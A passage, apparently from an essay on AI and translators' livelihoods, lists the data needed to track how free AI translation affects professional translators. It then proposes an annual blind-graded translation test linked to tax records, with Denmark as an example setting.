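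- The quality of free AI output for the same jobs, on the same scale, measured again whenever a much better model comes out.
- What buyers pay for a given improvement over the free version, including what they save on checking and correcting.
- Each person's rates, hours and total income over several years, with people who leave the profession still in the data.
- The number of beginners, and how much demanding work they get to practise on.

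None of this requires new methods. A translators' association could ask 300 members to translate the same few pages every year, add some chatbot translations, and have experts grade them all without knowing which is which. In a country such as Denmark, where researchers have already linked survey answers to official pay records, the association could work with researchers to link the grades to tax records. After two or three years, they could see whether the translators who scored closest to the chatbot had lost their work, or whether everyone's income had fallen.
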